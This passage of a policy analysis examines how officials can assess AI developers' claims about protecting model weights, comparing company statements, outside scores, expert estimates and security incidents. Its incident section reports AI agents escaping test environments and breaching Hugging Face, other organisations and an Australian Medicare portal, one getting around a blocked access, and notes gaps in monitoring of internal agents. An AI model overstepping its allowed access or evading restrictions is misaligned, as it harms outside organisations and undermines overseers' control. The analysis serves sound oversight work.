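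Anthropic keeps ASL-3 as a minimum and commits to publishing changes to it in its Risk Reports. For models that help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it recommends only that the industry take precautions against "opportunistic theft". It recommends roughly SL4 for models that could replace rare experts in designing new weapons or automate the work of top research teams. Under that recommendation, a developer need not defend its weights against a rival or a state that has accepted a credible safety regime of its own, so the recommended protections could change over time even if the wording does not.

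Anthropic's position on insiders is also stricter for the future than for the present. For models that can automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that even employees with the fullest access, up to the chief executive, should not gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. The company therefore expects insiders with access to matter a great deal eventually, but it has made no firm commitment about them so far. This does not contradict its 2025 reasoning, which concerned less capable models.

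Anthropic used to promise that a future ASL-4 standard would protect model weights against theft by states. AI Lab Watch noted in 2025 that no other company had said it wanted to do this. Anthropic's current policy replaces the promise with a research programme aimed at "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers". The company reported in April 2026 that the projects had started. Officials can check that the projects exist, but this does not show that the weights are protected.

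Anthropic's Risk Reports are the main source for statements about its current security. The company plans to publish one every three to six months, and the facts in each may be up to 30 days old when published. The first, in February 2026, included an appendix on the security of model weights. The second, published on 14 August, listed ten controls, including two-party approval, limits on outgoing data, and a rule that staff with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted them and did not identify the six. Readers therefore cannot tell whether two-party approval, for example, is complete or has a large exception.

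The policy provides for two kinds of outside check on these reports, and neither tests security by attempting a theft. Outside experts must review a Risk Report in full if it covers a model able to automate top research teams and contains significant redactions. Otherwise, the company may choose whether to commission a review. The February policy requires these reviewers to have experience evaluating dangerous abilities and tendencies in AI models, but does not mention experience in computer security. A separate review, about once a year, covers whether the company followed its own procedures. Anthropic states that this review does not cover substantive outcomes.

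### Admissions and what they are worth

The most useful statement about security in the August report may be the one about what Anthropic's protections do not cover. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wrote that they do not cover sophisticated insiders or states using novel chains of unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets that standard. It expects the problem to get harder because it keeps adding computers at suppliers whose security varies, attackers benefit from better AI faster than defenders do, and theft becomes more attractive as developers close off other ways to get unrestricted use of a model.

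A company gains little from announcing that a foreign state could probably steal its product, so an official has more reason to believe this than a claim of strong security. Anthropic also names the attacker in the statement about its own security, so a ministry could plan on the assumption that a determined state can get the weights. The part about other developers deserves less weight, because Anthropic can hardly know what every competitor has built. AI Lab Watch points out that companies' security is opaque and that a developer could not easily demonstrate its own level.

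Companies have other motives for admitting weakness, though. A company that wants rules for every developer has some reason to stress that none of them is secure. Anthropic has argued since 2023 that governments might have to step in. Its *Frontier Model Security*, published in July of that year, suggested that procurement or regulatory powers might eventually be needed to make security measures compulsory.

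Warnings in a share-offering prospectus are less useful to an official. Investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus, so its lawyers have good reason to warn that hackers might get in, whether its security is excellent or poor. Such a warning is informative only if it is specific, for instance if the company names a security control it lacks.

Anthropic also publishes figures on how it monitors its own AI models when they work on company systems. Its policy sets a goal of "eyes on everything", meaning central records of all critical development work, which AI searches for signs of trouble, including bad behaviour by employees and models. In August the company was some way short of this goal. ai.rud.is reports that one of Anthropic's monitors covered 25% of the consequential actions taken by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools.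 The monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of the most sensitive computers. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed.

These figures make the company look worse than the phrase "centralized monitoring" does, but they are much better evidence, because an inspector with access to the logs could check whether 25% is right.

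### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind's framework recommends a security level for each of several dangerous capabilities. For some, it recommends "security controls and detections at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2", and for others the level is higher, up to SL4. The company reserves roughly SL4 for models that could run the whole process of AI research at a competitive cost, and roughly SL3 for slightly less capable models. The framework refers to RAND's goals, not its benchmarks, so the company has not committed to any particular measure on RAND's lists.

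The only security level Google DeepMind said it had reached in 2025 was SL2, for its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model. RAND does not expect SL2 to stop an attack by an employee or by a criminal syndicate that spends months on one company.

AI Lab Watch finds Google DeepMind's SL2 claim entirely credible, although the company gave no support for it. That is reasonable, because SL2 is a modest level for a large technology company. But the claim adds little, since an official might well have assumed it without being told. AI Lab Watch considers SL3 the right level for the models of that time, because criminals who stole one might publish it. In its view, Google DeepMind had therefore truthfully disclosed that its security fell short. A government that had set SL3 as its own threshold could have reached the same conclusion from the company's statement, without an inspection.

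### OpenAI's High and Critical standards

OpenAI calls its two highest model capability levels High and Critical. In 2025 it published a security standard for High models and deferred the one for Critical models. The blog AI Lab Watch describes the High standard as a set of reasonable themes, too vague for anyone to tell whether a company meets it. OpenAI does not say which attackers the standard is meant to stop and which it excludes. The blog guesses that the themes amount to SL2 or slightly better, but this is one reader's impression and could be well off in either direction.

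The standard calls for OpenAI to share the findings of internal and independent security audits with people inside the company and to summarise them publicly. Such summaries could make OpenAI's other claims much more usable. But the standard does not specify how often they should appear or what they must contain, and AI Lab Watch asserts that OpenAI has ignored similar commitments before. An official could easily test this commitment by asking for the latest summary.

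OpenAI's statement about the result was even shorter. For the models it treated as High in biology, it said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. AI Lab Watch took this to mean the company believed it was meeting its High standard, though OpenAI did not say so outright.

A model is graded Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them. Someone who stole such a model could use it to commit further thefts, possibly from other AI developers. The 2025 standard covers only High models, so a statement that OpenAI meets it does not show how the company protects a Critical one. An official would need to ask for the document that describes those protections, and ask whether it specifies an attacker.

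### Commitments that depend on competitors

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each linked their safeguards to what their rivals do. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if it could rigorously confirm that another developer had released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. It would have to announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other company. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Anthropic, in its earlier policy, reserved the right to reduce its required safeguards if a competitor pulled ahead without equivalent ones, and said that it would then press the US government to act. xAI had no such clause.

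AI Lab Watch expects the highest levels of security to slow development, so a company that adopted them alone would fall behind. Because outsiders cannot see a company's security, each company also has grounds to suspect the others of cutting corners. Anthropic's current policy partly addresses this problem. If Anthropic clearly leads, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its serious competitors have strong protections, it will match them or delay until it can. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

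A government could remove much of the difficulty by checking every developer's security against the same standard. Anthropic says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their safety and which cases are good enough. Without a common standard, an official who relies on a published commitment also has to watch whether the condition attached to it has been triggered, perhaps by another company in another country.

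### Three sentences and the five conditions

A disclosure is decision-relevant if its claim has a definite meaning, there is reason to believe it, and a threshold, an authority and a timely remedy exist. This test can be applied to Anthropic's statement that it is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", Google DeepMind's statement that it has implemented SL2, and OpenAI's statement that it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks.

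Anthropic's sentence comes closest to a definite meaning, because the company lists which attackers its claim covers and which it does not. However, "highly" and "most" are imprecise, and it is unclear whether the claim covers data-centre staff. Google DeepMind's sentence describes a reasonably clear attacker, taken from RAND, but "generally aligned" makes it less clear. OpenAI's sentence does not identify an attacker or the quantity that the company has minimised.

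Anthropic offers the most support for its statements, including certificates that required outside audits, but none of it shows that the company's defences as a whole would hold. People believe Google DeepMind's statements because the company claims so little. OpenAI gives officials only its reputation to judge by.

The company, not a government, chose the threshold in each of the three sentences. Anthropic changed its threshold in the same month that it claimed to have met it. Google DeepMind measures itself against its own recommendation. OpenAI's threshold is the word "sufficiently", which leaves the company to judge both how much risk remains and how much is acceptable.

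The documents also do not give officials the authority to act. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and addresses California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in separate documents. A California official would need those documents, because the better-known policy is not written to satisfy the law. All three statements accompanied models that the companies were releasing or had released, so they came too late for an official who wanted to act before the weights existed.

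The three claims also differ in what it would take to disprove them. OpenAI could lose its weights to a lone amateur and still maintain that it had reduced the risk sufficiently and been unlucky. Google DeepMind's claim is easier to disprove, since a successful theft by one professional with a few weeks and $10,000 would be strong evidence against it. An inspector who found weights on an employee's laptop, contrary to RAND's SL2 benchmark, would also have good reason to doubt the claim, but the company could answer that it had promised to meet the security goal, not to follow RAND's list of measures. A theft from Anthropic by an ordinary criminal group would be strong evidence against its claim but would not quite refute it, because the claim includes the word "most". A theft by one of Anthropic's own researchers with access to the weights would be consistent with the claim.

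By this measure, xAI made the boldest claim. It said its security was "sufficient to prevent" theft of its critical model information by a motivated non-state actor, so a single theft by a criminal gang would disprove the claim. AI Lab Watch considers the claim very implausible, noting that even Google does not claim as much. But nobody can disprove it without detecting a theft, which may take years.

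The narrower statements are easier to disprove. Anthropic said in 2025 that any employee who needs access to model weights must get a second person's approval at the time of the request. An inspector could ask for the access records, pick 50 requests, and check whether a second person approved each one.

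## Outside scores and expert estimates of developers' security

Outsiders can rarely get a developer's access records, so researchers comparing companies usually score what the companies publish. A few people have also estimated which RAND security level developers have actually reached, generally with much less explanation.

### The promise to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen technology companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which was to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Three of these cover whether a company has security controls specifically for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats to its models, and whether it limits access to weights to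 staff whose jobs require it. The researchers gave no credit for general good practice in cybersecurity and counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

Weight security scored lowest of the eight commitments. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, but the results section gives 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company that the researchers did not consider a frontier developer. The detailed tables give it full marks by default, while the introduction lists it among the companies that scored zero. The companies earned 11 of a possible 48 marks (23%) if Palantir's three are counted and 8 (17%) if they are not.

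Neither average describes frontier developers well. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight remaining marks, 44% of the 18 available to them. Some of the others hardly develop models, and Wang and colleagues argue that a promise about weights made little sense for such companies.

The individual marks depended heavily on wording. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each scored two out of three. Anthropic was the only developer to earn the mark for an insider programme, but it missed the access mark because its policy described access controls without specifying that they covered model weights. The only reference beside OpenAI's zero for an insider programme is an article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", and the rules excluded press reports.

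Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 75.6% of the time before discussing their differences. Slightly more than half of the answers were yes, so two people guessing at random in that proportion would have agreed about 50% of the time. The 75.6% figure covers all 30 questions, and agreement on the three about weights may have been higher or lower. Because a company's security score is based on only those three questions, one disputed answer changes it by 33 points.

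### Marks for safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, assessed twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Unlike a yes-or-no question, this scale can distinguish a company that mentions a control from one that describes it properly. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". The median company scored 18% overall, and the best, Anthropic, scored 34%. A company that combined the best provisions in all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%.

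Scores for measures to keep weights from being stolen or leaving the company's control ranged from 0% to 74%, the widest range among the mitigation criteria. Amazon scored highest because its framework devotes nearly three pages to security and names specific encryption standards. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and xAI scored 0%. xAI's framework stated only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

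Eight companies appear in both studies. The table compares five of them, and the two studies do not rank these alike.

| Company | Wang and colleagues: weight security | Stelling and colleagues: security measures |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 33% | 74% |
| Anthropic | 67% | 40% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 67% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 40% |

Amazon's lead in the second column does not mean that its weights were better protected than Anthropic's. The studies used different documents from different dates. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so Anthropic got no credit for controls it had described elsewhere, such as in its ASL-3 report. They also scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

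The framework study gave each company separate scores for its security thresholds, meaning the protection it says it should have, and for the measures it describes. Meta received 75% for thresholds but 10% for measures, because it stated how tightly it would restrict access at each level of danger but gave little detail about how it would do so. OpenAI received 10% for thresholds and 40% for measures. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had the highest threshold score, 90%, partly for writing that theft by any malicious organisation, including a state-sponsored one, should be "highly unlikely". The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

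G42's 90% also shows that a company can score well without good security, because the criterion rewards a clear goal even if nobody has reached it. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that no frontier developer could yet withstand states using novel chains of software flaws.

Google DeepMind's marks raise a similar problem. The company was one of only two to score anything for a quantitative security threshold, and it earned 50% by citing RAND's levels. RAND gives dollar budgets and staff numbers for its attackers, but it does not put a number on how often a defence must hold.

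Stelling and colleagues also looked for evidence that the stated measures were good enough. Amazon scored highest, at 50%, for using formal methods (mathematical proofs that a system behaves as specified) on some of its controls. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described any substantial outside verification, and each received 25%. These scores are the most useful to an official because they show which companies claim to have evidence that a government could ask to see.

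### An index without a security score

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts in machine learning and AI governance graded the companies, and none scored above C+. The index gives no grade for security. The institute says it cannot assess investment in protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it.

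Security enters the index only as part of the grade for safety frameworks. Anthropic received B- in that category, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C- and xAI D. The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for matching dangerous capabilities to RAND security levels. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell from the B- what the panel thought of Anthropic's security.

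The Future of Life Institute also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this category, although its own panel did the grading. An official should therefore not count good scores from both as two independent findings. Both projects have to take companies' descriptions of themselves as true.

### How a secure but silent company would score

Suppose a company has protections that would satisfy RAND's SL4 but publishes only one sentence about security: "We take the security of our models seriously." It would earn none of Wang and colleagues' three marks and could expect about 0% for security measures on the framework study's scale, like xAI. A competitor with weak protections could come near the top of both lists by publishing three pages on encryption, insider monitoring and restricted access, even if its staff ignored most of these measures.

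Something like the first case may already have happened. IBM and Salesforce sell security services, which in Salesforce's case include protection against insider threats. Both scored zero on weight security because they did not disclose using such protections for their own models. Google earned its only mark for restricting access. It received nothing for securing its weights because, as Wang and colleagues wrote, "No information is given" about this for the training of its Gemini models. AI Lab Watch, by contrast, found Google DeepMind's later claim to have reached SL2 entirely credible.

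A low score is still some evidence of poor security, though weak, if well-protected companies tend to publish more. They might publish more because they have more to report, or less because their security staff discourage disclosure. Settling the question would require inspecting the companies that the researchers scored, which nobody has done. Stelling and colleagues make the more limited argument that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. That is a reasonable criticism of the document, but an official who restricted a company because of it might be penalizing the company only for describing its practices poorly.

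Wang and colleagues accept that publishing everything about security could weaken it. But at least one developer answered yes to each of their three questions, so they argue that the silent companies could disclose more without harming themselves. Their argument is persuasive for such general questions, because a thief learns almost nothing from hearing that a company has an insider programme. It is weaker for the kind of detail Amazon gives, but a company with good reasons to withhold that detail could still give it to a government in confidence.

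Scores are therefore more useful for choosing questions than for making decisions. Officials can ask a developer about any item on which it scored zero, and inspectors can use high scores to find statements specific enough to check.

### Estimates of the levels actually reached

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024), then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued for stricter government rules on security and wrote that "No companies are currently meeting SL3". He cited RAND for the definition of the security levels but gave no evidence for his judgement of the companies, and he did not claim to have inspected any of them.

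Belfield made his estimate in September 2024, when the first government evaluations of Claude 4 were still to come and Anthropic had not yet announced its ASL-3 protections, which it did in May 2025. His estimate could have been accurate when he wrote it but no longer accurate a year later.

He also infers too quickly that the companies cannot "likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". SL3 requires a company to stop both, so a company that falls short of SL3 may still be able to stop syndicates. If he meant that the companies lacked some of the measures on RAND's list, the inference is even weaker, because a company can reach the goal by other means.

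The later estimates mostly agree with him. AI Lab Watch put both OpenAI and Google DeepMind at about SL2 in 2025, but it relied only on public statements. Anthropic's claim in May 2025 to be protected against criminal groups does not contradict him, because SL3 also requires protection against employees with access, whom the company's claim left out.

Anthropic's August 2026 report, which again leaves out sophisticated insiders, supports the same conclusion. If "sophisticated" still means what it meant in Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company, which knows its own systems far better than Belfield did, falls short of SL3 by its own account nearly two years after his paper.

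Someone could accept all these facts and still say that the leading companies are at roughly SL3, perhaps because they are thinking only of outside attackers or counting controls. Suppose a company operates 240 of the 262 controls that RAND listed in August 2026. One expert might call that roughly SL3, while another might say that the company does not meet SL3. More inspection would not resolve this disagreement, because the experts agree about the company and differ only over the label. If they instead disagreed about whether a syndicate's attack would succeed, a penetration test could help.

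Anyone who estimates a developer's security should therefore state the estimate's date, scope and meaning as exactly as a developer should, and say which companies' defences they have seen from the inside. The security engineers on the SL5 Task Force may know a great deal about some companies. An engineer's judgement of their own employer's defences deserves more weight than Belfield's unsupported sentence, but their judgement of a competitor's defences may be based on gossip.

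None of these estimates puts a company at SL4, so a ministry that needs weights to be safe from the routine operations of leading state agencies can assume that they are not, whichever expert is right about SL3. The disagreement about SL3 does matter to a ministry worried about criminals, but no published estimate is good enough to settle it.

### Plans that stop short of SL5

AI Lab Watch has criticised the companies' plans as well as their present security. In 2025 it found that only Anthropic aimed to protect its weights against states, and Anthropic has since dropped that promise. The plans that cite RAND's security levels now go no higher than about SL4. Even if every company carried out its plan, a top-priority operation by a leading state could probably still steal the world's most valuable weights.

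Nobody knows how to reach SL5 while making full use of a frontier model, so a company cannot honestly promise it. Belfield also expects that companies may need help from their country's intelligence and security agencies at the upper end of the scale. A developer that promised SL5 anyway would be publishing the kind of vague assurance that officials should distrust.

Developers can reasonably decline to promise SL5 for this reason, but it is a poor excuse for not preparing. The SL5 Task Force wrote its draft so that developers could start early on buildings and hardware. An official could ask a developer whether the data centre it is now designing would meet the draft's requirements for shielding and for enclaves inside a single facility. An inspector could then check the developer's yes or no against the plans.

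## What security incidents have shown about the claims

A security breach shows outsiders things about a developer's defences that they could not learn by scoring its documents. Few such cases are public, and most involve design secrets, unauthorised use of a restricted model, or AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. Apart from the one or two leaks that RAND had counted by 2024, no theft of a leading model's weights seems to have become public. For each case, an official would want to know whether it contradicted the company's published statements or only gave reason to trust the company less.

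### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and copied details of its technology from an employee discussion forum. According to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual who was not working for a foreign state, so they saw no threat to national security and did not inform the FBI. The public found out in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff did, because two people spoke to reporters anonymously.

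The intrusion does not seem to have contradicted any specific public claim. OpenAI made its White House commitment to protect unreleased weights only later in 2023, and that commitment did not cover staff discussions. Under RAND's scales, the loss would count as a leak of algorithmic insights, for which no levels existed until July 2026.

OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual. If so, someone who would normally fall into OC1 or OC2, the two weakest classes of attacker on RAND's scale, had read employees' discussions of the company's latest technology. If they were wrong, a foreign service may have had the material for more than a year before anyone outside the company could investigate. Identifying an intruder is difficult, and by not calling the FBI the company gave up its best chance of having someone check its conclusion.

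After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and the company denied that his security concerns had led to it. By the time the breach became public, OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee whose members included a former head of the National Security Agency, but it is unclear whether the breach influenced that decision.

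### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, but did not contain model weights.

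Google had relevant controls at the time. The US Department of Justice's 2024 indictment lists guards, cameras, badge readers and a system that monitored and logged certain data transfers. Prosecutors had reason to describe Google's security favourably, since US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. Still, an auditor who asked in 2022 whether Google logged data transfers could correctly have recorded that it did, even though Ding kept uploading files for about a year.

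Google did notice a further upload on 2 December 2023. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, which draws on the indictment, describes what followed. Ding told an investigator he had wanted a record of his own work and had no intention of leaving. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted his copies. After signing, and less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. Google appears to have accepted his attestation without finding the earlier uploads.

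Google found the uploads only after a tip. The Wire China reports that on 29 December, Google's security staff heard about Ding's activities in Beijing, where he had presented himself to investors as the head of a start-up. They then searched the logs from his laptop and found hundreds of uploaded files, about 19 months after the first upload. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reports that security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China.

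The public learned of the theft from the indictment in March 2024, a little over two months after Google did. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He then sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*).

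Google locked Ding's laptop and suspended his network access. It does not seem to have said publicly whether it changed how it monitors uploads.

The theft did not contradict Google DeepMind's later claim to have reached SL2, because SL2 does not cover insiders. But it supports the RAND experts' worry about insiders, since the thief needed neither unusual skill nor much money. It also shows that officials learn little from being told that a company keeps logs unless they also find out how soon somebody reads them.

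### Mythos Preview and the contractor

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. According to VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, the company tightly limited access because of the risk of misuse. A handful of people in a private online forum were using the model on the day of the announcement. Fortune (2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reported that they got in partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that they still had access when the story appeared two weeks later. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

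Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the company saw no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Anthropic's statement suggests that it learned of the access from reporters, though it may have known earlier and not disclosed it. The company does not seem to have published what it found or what it changed at the vendor.

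Of these cases, this one comes closest to contradicting a published statement. Anthropic had told the public that only selected organisations could use the model, and according to Bloomberg that was untrue from the first day. But no report suggests that the group obtained the model's weights, so the incident does not affect the company's separate claim to be well protected against most attempts to steal them.

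The case weakens confidence in Anthropic's statements about its suppliers. In 2025 Anthropic said it required partners to adopt controls equivalent to its own, including protection against insiders. If that requirement covered this vendor, the vendor either did not meet it or met it and let outsiders in anyway. Otherwise, the requirement is narrower than an official might have assumed. Anthropic could clarify which of these is true.

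*Closing the AI Security Gap* treats the access as the most serious of three lapses at Anthropic that spring. In March a misconfigured publishing system had revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and later that month the company had accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The essay concludes that Anthropic has a "low baseline security posture", but it also puts frontier developers in general at roughly SL3 without explaining how it arrived at that level.

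Both judgements could be right. Anthropic's two lapses in March were accidental exposures, whereas RAND's levels concern how well a system withstands deliberate theft. A company could make both mistakes and still guard its weights to SL3. But anyone who relies on a company's list of 100 controls also relies on its staff to configure all of them correctly, and the mistakes are some evidence of how reliably staff do that.

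### Agents that broke into other organisations

In several cases in the summer of 2026, developers' own AI agents broke into organisations that had nothing to do with the tests the agents were undergoing. An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Nobody stole weights in these incidents, but they are evidence of how quickly a developer notices that something on its own systems is misbehaving.

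The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It was attacked from 11 to 13 July and made the attack public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. The law firm Sparke Helmore says OpenAI reported on 21 July that its agent had broken out of an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had since paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

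On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A month later the company said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Borak also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models and reports that the European Commission sent its information requests after these cases.

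These incidents did not clearly contradict the companies' published security claims. OpenAI's security standard was a list of themes, too vague for a single failure to disprove. Two weeks after its disclosure, Anthropic published figures showing that one of its monitors covered little of its models' work, which makes a missed break-in unsurprising.

An official could reasonably infer that both companies had gaps in how they monitored their agents, but not that a thief could have stolen the weights by the same route. Developers guard the machines that hold weights differently from the environments in which agents run tests, and some of those agents are supposed to use the internet. A cap on outgoing data that would make copying out a file of several terabytes take months would barely slow an ordinary web request, so the cap could be working as intended while an agent broke into someone else's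 server.

### The Medicare portal

The best-documented delay concerns a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the restriction. It reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

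The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the access to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to 10 September, which are 84 days apart. The gap is 83 days when both dates are given in the same time zone. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, government papers released on 23 November put the access between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in California, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI's email arrived early on 10 September, Australian time, when it was still 9 September in California.

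| Event | Date in eastern Australia | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
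| Prime minister's office learns of the incident | 19 September | 92 |
| Government tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known for up to 54 days that its agent had hacked an Australian government health portal. The company found the incident only because it had begun searching through billions of training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. The Australian government had not noticed either, and Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

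The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the incident and the portal's owner did not. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI later accepted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI sent its email to a public inbox for security tips that staff checked once a day. Australia's deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive earlier in September and said the chief executive did not mention the incident.

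The government was responsible for part of the remaining delay. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. By then OpenAI had adopted a timetable for disclosing incidents. Press reports that worried the minister's staff put the limits at six business days for cases ready to disclose and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation. If those limits run from when OpenAI documents an incident, the Medicare notice, which took about 20 business days, would have missed both.

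OpenAI was free to take that long. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that for now they could choose whether to tell anyone about break-ins by their agents, and said they would welcome a duty to report them. In November, the government accepted a review's recommendation to make such reports compulsory, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

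### Thefts that nobody has noticed

No theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known, but how much this should reassure an official depends on how often such thefts become public. If there is a 20% chance that a foreign state has stolen a given developer's weights in the past two years, and one in ten such thefts becomes public in that time, two years without a report lowers the chance only to about 18%. If the likely thieves were instead criminals, with the same 20% chance, and eight in ten of their thefts became public because they sell or post what they take, two years without a report would lower the chance to about 5%. These numbers are invented, but the lack of reports is clearly better evidence that criminals haven't stolen the weights than that states haven't.

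Theft of weights is also easy to miss because the thief only copies the files, and the model works as before. Ding's case suggests that copying can go unnoticed for a long time even when the company has logs of it and the person copying is an employee using his own account, not a state agency trying to hide.

Even when a company knows about a security incident, the public often learns of it from someone else. Journalists revealed the OpenAI intrusion and the access to Mythos Preview, prosecutors revealed Ding's theft, and the victim announced the Hugging Face attack. Reporters and prosecutors will not learn of every case, so companies have probably kept others to themselves, and outsiders cannot know how many.

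Counting the incidents that companies report could also mislead an official. If one developer has ten incidents in a year and detects and reports eight, while another has 40 and detects and reports four, the second would look twice as safe despite having four times as many incidents. Comparisons with OpenAI, which disclosed six more incidents in September, may be misleading in a similar way. Its list is long partly because it searched its old records, and a developer that has not done so may have a shorter list for that reason alone.

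An official should therefore ask how a company looked for incidents as well as how many it found. A company that has never looked could truthfully say, "We know of no theft." A statement such as "We checked every large transfer out of our weight servers since January, and an outside firm confirmed that the logs were complete" would be much better evidence, though a very capable intruder might have altered the logs.

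A company that expects to be penalized for each incident it reports has a reason not to look for incidents. Australia's review seems to account for this. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties.

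## How accurate self-assessment has proved under inspection

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between an AI developer's assessment of its own security and an inspector's. Such comparisons exist for other industries, and the clearest are of American defence contractors, who for years told the government how well they protected its information before anyone checked.

### The contractors' scale

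Many defense contractors hold "controlled unclassified information", such as technical data with a military use, which is not secret but must be protected. Their contracts require them to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. Firms bidding for a contract must attest that they comply or will comply, according to *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), a summary by the Defense Department's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General.

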